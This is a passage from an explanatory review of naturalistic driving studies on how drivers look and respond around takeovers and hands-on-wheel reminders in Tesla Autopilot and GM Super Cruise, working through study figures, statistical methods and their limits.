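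In simplified form, such a model for durations reads:

log(duration) = a + b × Autopilot + u + random variation

Here *a* sets the typical duration in manual driving, *b* is the effect of the variable Autopilot, which equals 1 when the system is on and 0 when it is off, and *u* is the effect of the individual driver. Because the model uses a logarithmic scale, effects multiply. If *b* were 0.4, an invented value, glances would be about 1.5 times as long with Autopilot on. A driver with a *u* of 0.2 would look for about 1.2 times as long as a typical driver, whether Autopilot was on or off. A similar model gives the probabilities that a driver's gaze moves from one area to another.

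The model assumes that the drivers' individual terms come from a common distribution. If a driver contributed only a few events, the model pulls that person's estimate toward the group, since a few events could easily be unusual. Estimates for drivers with many events stay close to their own data. Because the model is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible values for each quantity, with some more probable than others. A simulation can draw from those ranges, so its output reflects both the differences between drivers and the uncertainty left by a small sample.

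The model reproduced the observed glance patterns across drivers. Morando and colleagues propose it as a reference for assessing safety and setting targets for systems that manage drivers' attention. For instance, an engineer could add a braking car to thousands of simulated sequences and count how often the driver would still be looking down when it was too late to stop.

In the model, the next glance depends on the current one but not on the traffic, whereas real drivers look down less when the car ahead is close. All 290 events behind the model also ended with a driver calmly taking over, so it simulates how drivers look around when nothing goes wrong. Using it to study emergencies means assuming that drivers look around in the same way before an emergency. That is reasonable if the emergency comes without warning, but doubtful if the traffic has been getting denser.

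### Why drivers look up

The two 2021 papers show that glances change around a takeover, but not what prompts the change. A driver may decide to leave at the next exit, look up to check the lane, and then take the wheel. Another may look up out of habit, see brake lights, and brake. On video, both look up and then end the automation. Only the second driver caught a problem by watching the road, which is what drivers supervising partial automation have to do.

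Many takeovers are probably planned. Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023), in *Takeover Context Matters*, examined 525 Autopilot takeovers by eight men in the same MIT study and grouped them by how the car moved over the next ten seconds. The largest group, 324 takeovers, began at an average of 63 mph and involved little change in speed or direction. In about 40% of these, the car reached an exit, link road or minor road within a minute. The share was 50% in another group of 119 takeovers, in which the driver slowed markedly.

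A minute is a long window, so some of those drivers may have taken over for another reason and then happened to pass an exit. But the count also misses plans that did not involve an exit, such as changing lanes. Drivers also intervene because they would drive differently from the system. Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, asked 17 drivers of a system that controlled only speed to explain their interventions, and personal preference accounted for 53.7% of them.

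Planned takeovers still provide evidence about attention. Drivers who take the wheel in good time for an exit know roughly where they are and what they have to do next. But they can get that knowledge from a navigation system, and because the exit doesn't move, they can look at their lap for most of the approach without consequence. When their attention recovers before the takeover, this shows that they can prepare for a demand they know about, which is much easier than noticing an unexpected one.

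#### Taking over because of the car ahead

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides better evidence that drivers sometimes react to what they see. Its data set contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, about two-thirds of them from carmakers' own systems and the rest from openpilot, a driving system that owners add to their cars. Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers soon followed by an intentional lane change, a turn or a stop at a light, and those where the road context was unclear. In the remaining 6,206, the driver continued in the same lane or behind the same traffic.

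They then examined cases where a car running on automation was catching up with the vehicle ahead. They measured urgency by looming, the closing speed divided by the remaining gap. For example, at a closing speed of 4 meters per second and a gap of 40 meters, looming is 0.10 per second, and the cars will collide in ten seconds if the closing speed stays constant. To estimate how a person would respond, they fitted an equation to drivers' braking after 822 takeovers. The equation predicts harder braking when looming is greater, especially at high speed.

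For each moment before a takeover, the researchers went back one second and used the equation to simulate how a human would have driven from there. If, by the end of that second, the real car was closing in faster relative to the gap than the simulated car, they counted the difference as excess looming. In the example, a car that fails to brake for one second ends up 36 meters from the vehicle ahead, with looming of 0.11. If the simulated driver would have reduced looming to 0.09, the excess is 0.02.

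Drivers were more likely to take over when excess looming was higher. Among 1,887 episodes, 308 of which ended in a disengagement, each additional 0.01 of excess looming raised the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second by about 20%, so an excess of 0.02 would raise them by about 44%. The analysis accounted for the current looming and its rate of change, and the main sample included only episodes in which the driver had not touched the controls in the three seconds before the closing began. The association would be hard to explain if all these drivers were following a plan made earlier.

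However, adding excess looming made the model only slightly better at distinguishing moments before a disengagement from other moments. Its score rose from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The recordings also did not include the driver's face. The drivers may have been watching throughout, or may have looked up because they felt the car's speed was wrong.

The danger also continued after drivers took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. Some takeovers in everyday driving therefore leave less room than the calm ones in the MIT glance studies. This does not prove that the drivers reacted late, because braking takes time to slow the car.

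#### What comes before a takeover

*Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), an MIT analysis of two drivers, combined video, location and vehicle data from 98 trips with Autopilot, about 97 hours of driving over three years. Its statistical models linked even small turns of the steering wheel and small changes in speed to disengagement. The type of road and the driver's experience were associated with the probability of using the automation. Speed and surrounding vehicles had little influence while the car was traveling steadily.

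The steering and speed changes that the abstract describes as causes of disengagement are poor evidence of why the driver acted. Turning the wheel against Autopilot or pressing the brake switches it off, so a wheel movement just before the system goes off is often the takeover itself. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had started to brake or steer before the automation switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second.

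The weak influence of surrounding vehicles is also compatible with Wang and Zhou's result on looming. In steady traffic, nearby cars give the driver no particular reason to intervene, however many there are, but a car that is getting closer too fast does. The data also come from only two drivers, so any association could reflect one person's routes or preferences.

The BATON data set shows how much of the apparent warning before a takeover comes from the driver's own movements. Wang and colleagues trained models on five-second stretches of driving to predict whether the driver would take over within the next three seconds. The models could use video of the road and cabin, vehicle signals and the position of the car ahead. The researchers scored the models on how well they ranked true takeovers above false alarms. Random guessing would score roughly the share of stretches that precede a takeover.

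When the models were given the driver's braking, acceleration and steering, the best scored 0.514, compared with 0.120 for guessing. The team then removed those inputs and used only stretches of driving that ended at least one second before the driver began to act. The best score fell to 0.070, compared with 0.035 for guessing. Giving the models 30 to 60 seconds of earlier driving did not help.

If drivers reliably looked up several seconds before taking over, and seldom did so otherwise, the cabin video should have made prediction easier. If it didn't, drivers may look up only in the last second, or they may look up just as often without taking over, as they would during regular supervision. The features that the models extracted from the video may also have been too coarse to capture a brief eye movement, and Wang and colleagues suggest that better measurement of gaze could help. The test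 included only 92 takeovers, so it could also have missed a weak signal.

To tell these possibilities apart, a study would need to compare drivers' glances before a takeover with the same drivers' glances at similar moments when they left the automation on, which none of these studies did. If drivers look up equally often in both cases, the look is part of their routine, whereas looking up mainly when an exit is near means they are preparing for something they already planned. A study would also need to record when a hazard first became visible, since a driver who looked up before then cannot have been responding to it.

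Fridman and colleagues at MIT (2019) interpreted Autopilot disengagements as evidence that drivers stayed watchful. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, they annotated 18,928 disengagements, identified 8,729 difficult situations, and judged the driver's response timely in every one. But a driver who overlooked a hazard and never intervened would usually have left no disengagement to annotate. The sample therefore favors drivers who noticed hazards, and their timely responses are compatible with the long glances away from the road that Morando and colleagues measured.

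## When the car ends the automation

Drivers who end the automation themselves choose the moment, but a request from the car can arrive while they are looking at a phone or talking to a passenger. Such system-initiated disengagements were rare in MIT's Autopilot recordings, but they are common in General Motors' Super Cruise, which works only on mapped highways and needs lane markings that its sensors can detect. MIT researchers Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, who also worked on the Autopilot glance studies, recorded drivers' eyes and hands around these requests for *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving* (2023).

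### A month with Super Cruise

Fourteen drivers from the Boston area who commuted partly by highway each had a 2018 Cadillac CT6 for a month. They first received half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of practice on the road. The car's Super Cruise system let them drive with their hands off the wheel while a camera tracked the direction of their heads.

The drivers covered 5,514 miles with Super Cruise on, and the car disengaged it 265 times, about once every 21 miles. One driver had no such disengagements and another had 52, about a fifth of the total. Gershon and colleagues accounted for these differences between drivers in their statistical models. They analyzed the 187 events in which the driver's eyes and hands were visible and Super Cruise had been on for at least ten seconds. The car stepped down to ACC in 89% of these events and returned directly to manual driving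 in the other 11%.

Some requests came because the road no longer suited the system, as in a construction zone. Others came because the driver had accelerated beyond the point where ACC could brake, or because a sensor or another part of the system had failed. Most came in easy conditions, with 75% in daylight and 91% on dry roads, partly because of when people drive and when they choose to use automation. Only 3% came on ramps and 3.4% in construction zones and tunnels, so most drivers had no ramp, construction zone or tunnel in view to explain the request.

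Researchers from the University of Michigan and General Motors had far more data on causes, though no video. For *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues collected over-the-air data from 2,642 CT6s for 14 months. They sorted 137,548 takeover requests by what preceded them:

| What preceded the request | Share of requests | Average time until the driver steered |
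|---|---|---|
| A system limit, such as undetectable lane markings or the end of the mapped road | 58% | 2.77 s |
| A reminder to pay attention | 24% | 2.66 s |
| The driver steering, for example onto an exit ramp | 12% | 1.73 s |
| The driver switching the system off without taking the wheel | 4% | 1.75 s |
| A system fault | 2% | 2.72 s |

The fleet had one request for every 8.8 minutes of Super Cruise driving, or roughly every ten miles at its average speed. Requests due to system limits and faults came about once every 17 miles, which is close to the rate in Boston, and roughly once for every three times a driver switched the system on. Drivers of these cars therefore regularly practice taking over on request, which Autopilot drivers mostly do not.

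### How quickly the hands return

Before the request, the Boston drivers had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time and both hands on it 3% of the time. This barely changed for the first 0.6 seconds after the request. Many drivers took hold of the wheel over the next 0.9 seconds, and from 1.5 seconds onward the hands-free share was low and stable. *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, a conference paper by Gershon, Mehler and Reimer on the same events, reports an average hands-free share of 21% shortly after the request. Some of those drivers may have switched Super Cruise back on and let go again, rather than ignored the request.

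#### Finding the changepoints

The times of 0.6 and 1.5 seconds come from changepoint detection, a statistical method for finding when a series of measurements changes its pattern. The team lined up the 187 events at the moment of the request and calculated the share of drivers with no hand on the wheel in each video frame. A preliminary test showed that this share did more than fluctuate around a steady trend. The team then used an algorithm called PELT to choose where to divide the record into segments.

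In a simplified example with invented numbers, six successive readings of the hands-free share are 80, 78, 79, 20, 22 and 21%. If they form a single segment, their average is 50%, and the squared differences from that average add up to 5,050. Splitting the series after the third reading gives two segments with averages of 79% and 21%, and the squared differences from each segment's own average add up to only 4.

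Adding divisions never worsens the fit to the readings, so the algorithm adds a penalty for each one. With a penalty of 50, the squared differences plus penalties total 54 for one division, compared with 5,050 for none. Separating the 80 from the 78 and 79 as well would reduce the squared differences to 2.5 but raise the total to 102.5, so the algorithm keeps one division.

In the Super Cruise data, the algorithm found two changepoints in hand position after the request. Gershon and colleagues called the three segments lag, response and recovery. Behavior looks the same in the lag as it did before the request, changes sharply in the response, and settles or begins to return to normal in the recovery. The changepoints describe the group's average, so one driver may have grabbed the wheel immediately while another took four seconds.

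#### The cost of having both hands off

Takeover time, by contrast, is measured in individual events, from the request until the driver steers actively enough to change the state of the automation. It averaged 2.4 seconds when the driver had both hands off the wheel and 1.8 seconds when at least one hand was already on it.

At 70 mph, a car travels about 31 meters per second, so it covers 19 meters (62 feet) in the extra 0.6 seconds and 75 meters in the full 2.4 seconds. Super Cruise kept centering the car in its lane during that time, until the driver steered. The delay matters more if the car can no longer detect the lane markings it steers by, or if the driver needs to steer around something.

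Moving a hand to the wheel explains only part of the takeover time. Drivers who already had a hand there still took 1.8 seconds to notice the request and steer firmly enough for the system to register it, compared with an average of 2.4 seconds for hands-free drivers. Because the takeover requires this steering, the group's hands could settle at 1.5 seconds, before the average hands-free takeover was complete.

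The 0.6-second difference may also overstate the effect of hand position. Drivers chose for themselves whether to hold the wheel, and a driver who sees roadworks ahead may both take hold of it early and steer sooner. Similarly, in the fleet data, drivers responded about a second faster when they had prompted the request themselves, but they also expected it and often already had a hand on the wheel. LeBlanc and colleagues advise against reading much into smaller differences, because the cars reported their state only once a second and every request lasted at least one second by design.

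Drivers took no longer to respond to requests that followed an attention reminder than to those caused by system limits, although inattentive drivers might be expected to respond more slowly. The reminder may have alerted these drivers before the request came. Some may also have been watching the road already, since the reminder can appear when the camera loses track of the eyes or head.

These averages give little information about drivers who do not respond. Of the fleet cars that used Super Cruise, 32% had at least one lockout after the system classified the driver as unresponsive. Six times, a car stopped in its lane because the driver still had not taken over. In two of those cases, the car had been traveling at over 60 mph within the previous minute. LeBlanc and colleagues could not tell whether the drivers were asleep or ill, were testing the system, or had steered too lightly for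 it to detect. Fourteen people driving for a month each are too few to show how often such failures happen.

### Where the eyes go

Drivers' eyes took much longer than their hands to settle. The table shows where drivers looked before and after the request. The ten-second figures come from the journal article and the five-second figures from the conference paper.

| Area | 10 s before | 10 s after | 5 s before | 5 s after |
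|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 80% | 69% | 83% | 68% |
| Instrument cluster and steering wheel | 6% | 24% | 8% | 27% |
| Down and center stack | 8% | 3% | 5% | 2% |

Glances at the road began to fall 0.3 seconds after the request and stayed at their lowest level until 6.1 seconds, enough time for a car at 70 mph to travel about 190 meters. Glances then began to recover, but even then drivers looked at the road less than they had before the request. The coding stopped at ten seconds, so the time to full recovery is unknown.

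For more than four seconds, most drivers had a hand on the wheel but were still looking repeatedly at the instrument cluster. A test that measured only hands would count them as recovered too early. By contrast, drivers who disengaged Autopilot themselves looked at the road more after taking over.

#### Averages and medians

Gershon and colleagues also modeled the median share of glances at the road across events. It fell from 91% to 69%, much more than the 11-point drop in the average.

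A few events in which drivers look at the road very little can make the average much lower than the median. For example, if drivers look at the road for 100, 95, 91, 75 and 39% of the time in five events, the median is 91% but the average is 80%. Before the request, most drivers watched the road nearly all the time, while a minority looked away a lot. Afterward, the average and the median were both 69% because looking away had become typical.

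At the 85th percentile, the share of time drivers spent watching the road fell from 100% before the request to 79%. At the 15th percentile, it fell only from 58% to 54%. The overall decline therefore came mainly from the loss of the long, almost uninterrupted spells of watching the road that had been common before the request, rather than from a few confused drivers.

The median cluster share rose from 14% to 25%, while the average rose from 6% to 24%. The two starting figures cannot describe the same set of equally weighted events, because if half of the events had a cluster share of at least 14%, the average would be at least 7%. The model may have included only events in which the driver looked at the cluster, or it may have given less weight to drivers with many events. The close agreement between the median and the average after the request fits the first explanation, because by then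 nearly everyone was looking at the cluster. The average is the better guide to how much the group's behavior changed.

#### More looks, not longer ones

Drivers looked away from the road more often after the request, but each look lasted about as long as before. The average glance at the instrument cluster lasted 0.71 seconds before the request and 0.84 seconds after, and glance duration did not change statistically significantly for any off-road area. Long glances at the road became rarer, with the 85th-percentile duration falling from 6.63 seconds to 1.77.

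The number of gaze shifts between areas rose from 845 to 1,218 across the 187 events, or from about 4.5 to 6.5 per event. When a look at the road ended, the probability that the next look went to the cluster rose from 0.42 to 0.69. The probability of a look at the mirrors fell from 0.28 to 0.18, although a driver taking over the steering might have good reason to check them.

In the conference paper, drivers' gaze moved from the road to the cluster 262 times before the request and 412 times after it, a rise of 57%. Moves back to the road rose by 222%, from 156 to 503. These increases are hard to reconcile, because drivers almost always looked back at the road after looking at the cluster. If a look spanned the request, the move to the cluster may have been counted before it and the move back after it. The combined total, which is less affected by this problem, more than doubled, from 418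 to 915.

Short looks away from the road are safer than long ones. But a driver may need more than a brief look at the road to judge whether the car ahead is slowing, and repeatedly switching between the road and a display leaves less time for that judgment.

### What the drivers were looking for

Drivers only had to steer to satisfy the request. They didn't have to put down a phone or stop using the center screen, yet the share of time they spent looking down or at the center stack fell from 8% to 3%. Some drop was expected because they looked at the cluster more. But if that extra time had come proportionally from every other area, the road's share would have fallen to about 65% and the share for the lap and center stack to only about 6.5%. Drivers instead kept more of their gaze on the road and cut the glances most likely to involve secondary tasks, which is good evidence that they took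 the request seriously for at least ten seconds.

Drivers may have looked at the cluster for several reasons. A takeover request makes a light bar on the steering wheel flash red, and the coders counted looks at the wheel together with looks at the cluster. A driver who glanced at the light bar, or checked where to put a hand, would have added to the 24% even if they weren't looking for more information. But noticing a red light should take one or two looks, and the increase lasted nearly six seconds.

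Gershon and colleagues think drivers were trying to find out why the automation had disengaged or what state it was in. Both explanations are plausible. The red light signals that drivers must steer but not why, and most of the requests occurred away from tunnels, ramps and roadworks, which could have explained them. Drivers also need to know whether ACC is still controlling the speed, as it was in 89% of the events.

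Drivers may instead have been waiting to switch Super Cruise back on. In the fleet data, the median gap between periods of use within the same drive was 49 seconds. A driver who wants the system back has reason to keep checking whether it is available, even after understanding why it stopped. Video does not show whether a driver is waiting or confused, because in both cases the driver looks at the same display.

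#### How the display could cause the pattern

Other evidence also suggests that people found the Super Cruise display hard to follow. In 2018, while developing its own system, Ford had more than 40 people drive a CT6 with Super Cruise on a Michigan highway. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers but Carmakers Push for More* (2026), 80% of them missed an initial flashing green light but noticed later warnings. A quarter wrongly believed that Super Cruise would bring the car back if its steering failed and the car left the lane.

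The article describes the green light as a warning to take back control, but LeBlanc and colleagues describe flashing green as a reminder to watch the road and flashing red as the request to steer. Ford's finding therefore concerns a milder alert than the one in the MIT study. Ford was also testing a competitor's product, and its participants had much less experience with it than the Boston drivers did. General Motors told The Wall Street Journal that the results do not reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with hands-free driving.

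Ford found similar problems in a 2019 test of a system it was developing. In that test, 60% of drivers expected the car to reposition itself after leaving the lane. When Ford simulated an event that required a takeover, 10% of drivers did not respond to the first prompts. Ford says it then refined the graphics and messages, and that almost everyone in its pre-launch tests understood the critical features after one drive. Understanding a feature during a test is easier than working out what has changed when a request comes without warning on a commute.

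Experienced users can also misread the system's state. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, about 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users reported that the system had at some point switched off and would not turn back on. Some had mistaken a temporary suspension for a lockout.

The information may also be spread over too many places. SAE International slides on the 2021 Cadillac Escalade describe a steering-wheel light bar that shows system status alongside other alerts and displays. A driver who sees the light may have to look elsewhere for the details. A single look at a short message might tell drivers the reason and confirm that cruise control is still on. Gershon and colleagues recommend clearer information of this kind. If the display causes this pattern, such a message should shorten the six seconds of repeated checking. If drivers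 are mainly waiting to switch the system back on, the message would help only if it also told them when they could.

### Larger data sets without the eyes

Gershon and colleagues suggested making the same measurements in Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise. Data sets published since then cover many more cars, but they contain counts of disengagements and no record of where the driver looks. For BlueCruise, the NTSB has a trip log of one driver's hand responses before the fatal San Antonio crash, but that can't show how drivers in general respond in everyday traffic.

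Safe-D's 2024 analysis of 47 Subarus, whose systems require hands on the wheel, covers 20,043 disengagements. In 11% of them, the car had issued a request to intervene within the previous five seconds. In more than 85% of those cases, the driver's hands had been off the wheel for less than five of the previous 30 seconds. By contrast, the Super Cruise drivers were hands-free 78% of the time. The Subaru analysis does not include takeover times, so the two groups cannot be compared on that measure.

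The Subaru data also show that system-initiated disengagements are hard to identify from vehicle signals alone. In 4,575 cases, the driver had not braked, accelerated or steered sharply in the two seconds before the automation went off. Only 20% of these cases had a request to intervene, and 61% had no warning. Some of those drivers may have turned the automation off themselves by pressing a button.

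*ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier release of the data that Wang and Zhou later expanded, has the same problem. It contains 15,659 disengagements by 327 drivers in cars from 22 brands, and labels 13.7% of them as system disengagements. A disengagement gets this label if the car registered no steering, braking or acceleration by the driver from 0.2 seconds before the automation switched off to 0.5 seconds after. The label could therefore include cases where the driver pressed a cancel button, and would exclude those where the driver braked in response to a request. This makes the 13.7% a rough estimate of how often the car ends the automation. The 265 Super Cruise requests, which coders checked on video, are better evidence of what happens when it does.

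#### What happens to the car

The fleet data provide some evidence on whether the seconds after a request are dangerous. LeBlanc and colleagues compared braking in the five seconds after Super Cruise disengaged with the same car's braking on the same stretch of road, at a similar time of day, under manual control or ACC. Because some slowing is normal when the automation ends, they used braking harder than 1 meter per second squared as a reference and tested whether even harder braking was more common than the reference would predict.

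After requests unrelated to an exit or the driver's attention, the odds of braking harder than 2.6 meters per second squared were about 2.2 times as high as expected on this basis. Hard braking was no more likely than expected after requests that followed an attention reminder. If surprise alone caused the hard braking, inattentive drivers should also have braked hard more often, although the earlier reminder may have prepared them. A simpler explanation is that the traffic or road conditions that ended the automation also made braking necessary. The data did not show whether the driver or the car applied the brakes.

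Wang and Zhou's recordings suggest that a driver's attention would matter most about 1.2 seconds after the automation switches off, when the average time to collision in takeovers with braking was lowest. Most of those takeovers were the driver's own choice, but if the timing is similar after a Super Cruise request, the lowest point would come about three to four seconds after the request, when drivers are still looking repeatedly at the cluster. ACC could usually still brake for a car ahead at that point, except in the 11% of events (about 21 of 187) that ended in fully manual driving. Those events are too few to show reliably how drivers divide their attention when they also have to control the speed.

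## How drivers respond to hands-on-wheel reminders

Hands-on-wheel reminders can be much more frequent than takeover requests, and they require much less of the driver. The Super Cruise drivers in Boston received a takeover request about once every 21 miles. Mueller and colleagues studied fourteen drivers new to partial automation, who drove 12,161 miles with Tesla's Autopilot on in a month and received 3,858 reminders. That is about one every three miles, or roughly one every three minutes at 65 mph. A slight turn of the steering wheel was enough to end most of them, and the car kept steering itself.

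The detailed figures come from a September 2024 preprint. Mueller and colleagues report the same numbers of drivers and lockouts and the same trends in the abstract of the journal version, published in May 2025.

### From silent icon to lockout

Autopilot's monitoring in these cars relied on steering torque. When the sensor registered too little force for too long, a sequence of up to four phases began on the central display.

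| Phase | Display | Sound | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small icon of gray hands on a wheel, a message to turn the wheel slightly, a flashing blue light | None | Up to about 15 s |
| 2 | The hands turn red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | Up to about 10 s |
| 3 | Same icon and message, with the light flashing faster | Two short tones | Leads quickly to phase 4 |
| 4 | Large red icon and a message that automatic steering is unavailable for the rest of the drive | Continuous tone | Phases 3 and 4 together averaged 8.9 s |

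The lockout in phase 4 came with a slowdown. Three times the sequence jumped from the silent icon straight to phase 4, and some early phases lasted only a fraction of a second. The exact rules are proprietary and depend on the road and the driver's behavior, so drivers could learn the usual timing but could not rely on it.

The video showed how drivers ended 3,125 of the reminders. They ended 82% of these by nudging the steering wheel, usually by hand but 126 times with a knee or another part of the body. They ended another 18% by toggling one of the wheel's small scroll dials, and the remaining 21 by pressing the stalk for the turn signals or gears.

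Drivers can give any of these inputs without looking at the road. The scroll wheels are an especially weak sign of attention, because drivers also use them to operate the display. Autopilot treated a turn of a scroll wheel the same as torque on the steering wheel, so a driver changing a setting on the screen may have met the monitor's requirement without intending to.

### What happens during a reminder

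About 98% of the reminders ended in the first phase, before any sound. They lasted 3.1 seconds on average and never more than 15. Drivers with both hands off the wheel when a reminder began took 2.6 seconds on average to touch it. The Super Cruise drivers reached the wheel sooner after a takeover request, but that request was a red light on the wheel, which is more urgent and harder to miss than a small silent icon on a screen to one side.

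In 52% of the first-phase cases with usable video (1,600 of 3,082), the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel, but the torque sensor had apparently not registered it. Tesla had tried to explain this limitation to drivers in 2018 by changing the message from "Hold Steering Wheel" to "Apply light force to steering wheel", according to a release note archived on the website Not a Tesla App. Tesla expected the clearer wording to make the alert less frequent.

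Mueller and colleagues estimated how drivers divided their time before, during and after each reminder. Each cell below gives the three estimates in that order. "Down or over the shoulder" excludes the display, and the last row covers activities such as using a phone, eating or talking to a passenger.

| Share of time | First-phase reminders | Escalated reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the road, windows or mirrors | 77%, 56%, 74% | 62%, 45%, 50% |
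| Looking down or over the shoulder | 11%, 12%, 9% | 19%, 24%, 20% |
| No hands on the wheel | 48%, 40%, 35% | 33%, 33%, 17% |
| Activities unrelated to driving | 26% before, 23% after | 49% before, 47% after |

During a first-phase reminder, the share of time drivers spent looking at the display rose from 12% to 32%. Super Cruise drivers similarly shifted their gaze to the instrument cluster. Over three seconds, the increase is about 0.6 seconds, enough for one brief look at the message. Almost all of that time came from looking less at the road. On average, drivers who were looking at their laps mostly kept doing so.

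The Tesla reminder required drivers to apply a small force to the wheel. Drivers then looked back at the road, but no more than they had before the reminder. Activities unrelated to driving fell by only three percentage points. After a Super Cruise takeover request, by contrast, drivers looked at the lap and center stack much less than before.

The reminders had a modest effect even on drivers' hands. Drivers had no hands on the wheel for 48% of the time before a first-phase reminder and 35% after it. Over ten seconds, that difference equals 1.3 more seconds with a hand on the wheel. In 37% of all clips with usable video of the hands, the driver took both hands off again within the ten seconds, after an average of 1.6 seconds.

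The figures for escalated reminders are much less certain because many of those clips lack glance data. The fall in hands-free time from 33% to 17% was not statistically significant. But drivers spent about half of the time before these reminders on something unrelated to driving, nearly twice as much as before the other reminders. A driver holding a phone is more likely to miss a silent icon for 15 seconds than a driver whose hand is resting too lightly on the wheel.

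A statistical model of the odds that a reminder would escalate supports this. Each additional ten percentage points of time spent on unrelated activities was associated with 9% higher odds of escalation, and each additional ten points of time with two hands on the wheel was associated with 15% lower odds. However, the measurements included the time during the alert. A driver who responds by putting both hands on the wheel usually stops the alerts from escalating, so this response accounts for part of the link between two hands and fewer escalations.

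### How the reminders changed over a month

First-phase reminders became more frequent over the four weeks, while escalated reminders became rarer. The rates below are estimates that account for differences between drivers.

| Week | First-phase reminders | Per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Escalated reminders | Per 1,000 Autopilot miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 793 | 262 | 38 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 866 | 284 | 17 | 2.5 |
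| 3 | 1,023 | 328 | 8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1,104 | 331 | 9 | 1.5 |

First-phase reminders per mile rose by 26% between the first and last weeks (95% confidence interval 15% to 38%), while escalated reminders per mile fell by 64% (23% to 83%). The raw counts changed more, with first-phase reminders rising by 39% and escalated reminders falling by 76%.

Extra driving can explain the first of these differences. If people drove about 10% farther with Autopilot in the last week, a 26% rise per mile would raise the count by about 39%. But extra driving cannot explain why the count of escalated reminders fell by more than the rate, because more miles should have made the rate fall by more than the count.

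The likely explanation is that the model largely compares each driver's reminders over time, and some drivers had many more escalated reminders than others. Suppose one driver has 30 escalated reminders in 100 miles in the first week and 6 in 50 miles in the last. The count falls by 80%, but this driver's rate falls by only 60%, from 0.30 to 0.12 per mile. Meanwhile, a second driver who never has an escalated reminder may drive enough extra miles to raise the group's total mileage. The study's figures would fit this pattern if the drivers most prone to escalated reminders used Autopilot less as the month went on.

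The confidence interval around the 26% is probably too narrow. Drivers received an average of 276 reminders each, with a standard deviation of 381, so a few people accounted for a large share of the total. The model used a separate starting rate for each driver but the same proportional weekly change for all of them. With only fourteen drivers, large changes in the habits of one or two could have produced much of the rise.

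#### Hands, eyes and secondary tasks

Drivers' hand behavior changed most. Drivers had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of the reminders in the first week, but only 43% by the fourth. Across the whole period around first-phase reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Drivers who let go after a reminder did so about 1.1 seconds sooner in the fourth week than in the first.

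Drivers also spent more of this time on activities unrelated to driving, an increase of nine percentage points. Looks down or over the shoulder increased by the same amount.

However, looks at the display fell by eight points, so the share of time spent looking at the road must have stayed nearly constant. IIHS's statement that drivers looked away from the road more often as they learned how the reminders worked is true only if looks at the display do not count as looking away. The change may still be for the worse, because reading the speed or checking Autopilot's status involves attending to the car and looking at a phone does not. But annotators could not tell whether a look at the display concerned driving, so it is unclear how much attention the drivers lost.

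Mueller and colleagues annotated only the seconds around reminders, so they could not measure how drivers' attention changed over whole trips. They also could not separate growing familiarity with Autopilot from growing familiarity with the car. Both were new to every participant, so some early looks at the display may have happened because drivers were still learning where things were.

### Whether drivers responded faster

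Mueller and colleagues conclude in their abstract that people learned to respond more quickly to alerts. The average first-phase reminder shortened from an estimated 3.45 seconds in the first week to 3.08 in the fourth. Nearly all of that drop came just after the first week, and reminders did not get any shorter after that.

Hands-off drivers were no faster to touch the wheel in the fourth week (2.81 seconds) than in the first (2.77 seconds). According to the paper's results section, they responded in the same amount of time. If they had learned to notice the icon earlier, they should also have touched the wheel earlier.

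Drivers may instead have learned that they must turn the wheel slightly to clear the reminder. A new user who is already touching the wheel may be puzzled by a message about turning it and grip harder before trying a small turn, but after a week would know to turn it at once. Drivers whose hands were off the wheel may likewise have learned to turn it as they touched it. The average reminder lasted 0.7 seconds longer than the average time to touch the wheel in the first week, but only 0.3 seconds longer in the fourth. The two averages cover different sets of reminders, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits a change in technique better than a change in alertness.

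The fall in escalated reminders is stronger evidence of faster responses, because it concerns the slowest ones. The share of reminders that went beyond the first phase fell from 4.6% in the first week to 0.8% in the fourth week. In most of these cases, the driver let the silent phase run for nearly its full 15 seconds. Drivers could largely stop waiting that long without reacting any sooner to the typical reminder. The abstract's statement is therefore right about very late responses and about how long the alerts lasted, but not about how soon drivers' hands returned to the wheel.

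### False alarms and learned timing

Mueller and colleagues interpret the trends as support for their hypothesis that lapses become shorter but more frequent as drivers learn the reminder sequence. On this view, reminders limit how long drivers stop paying attention, but drivers also learn from them how long they can ignore the wheel before something unpleasant happens. The team cites survey evidence that regular users find reminders only mildly annoying and lockouts much worse, which would give drivers a reason to avoid lockouts but not the first reminder.

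A less troubling explanation is that many of the reminders were false alarms, which could become more frequent as drivers relax their grip. In *Tesla adds Driver Monitoring System, DMS to Model 3 and Model Y*, Nuno Cristovao criticizes the torque sensor for sometimes prompting attentive drivers whose hands are on the wheel.

False alarms account for many of the reminders but probably not for the increase. Multiplying the weekly rates by the share of reminders that began with a hand on the wheel gives a rough estimate of each kind:

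| Per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 210 | 142 |
| Reminders that began with both hands off | 52 | 189 |

Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel fell by about a third, while those that began with both hands off more than tripled. This estimate assumes that clips with missing hand data resemble the rest, and a few heavy users could have shifted the shares. But the 33-point rise in hands-free time, which accounts for differences between drivers, is almost as large as the 37-point fall in the share of reminders that began with a hand on the wheel. Drivers were therefore letting go of the wheel, not just holding it more lightly.

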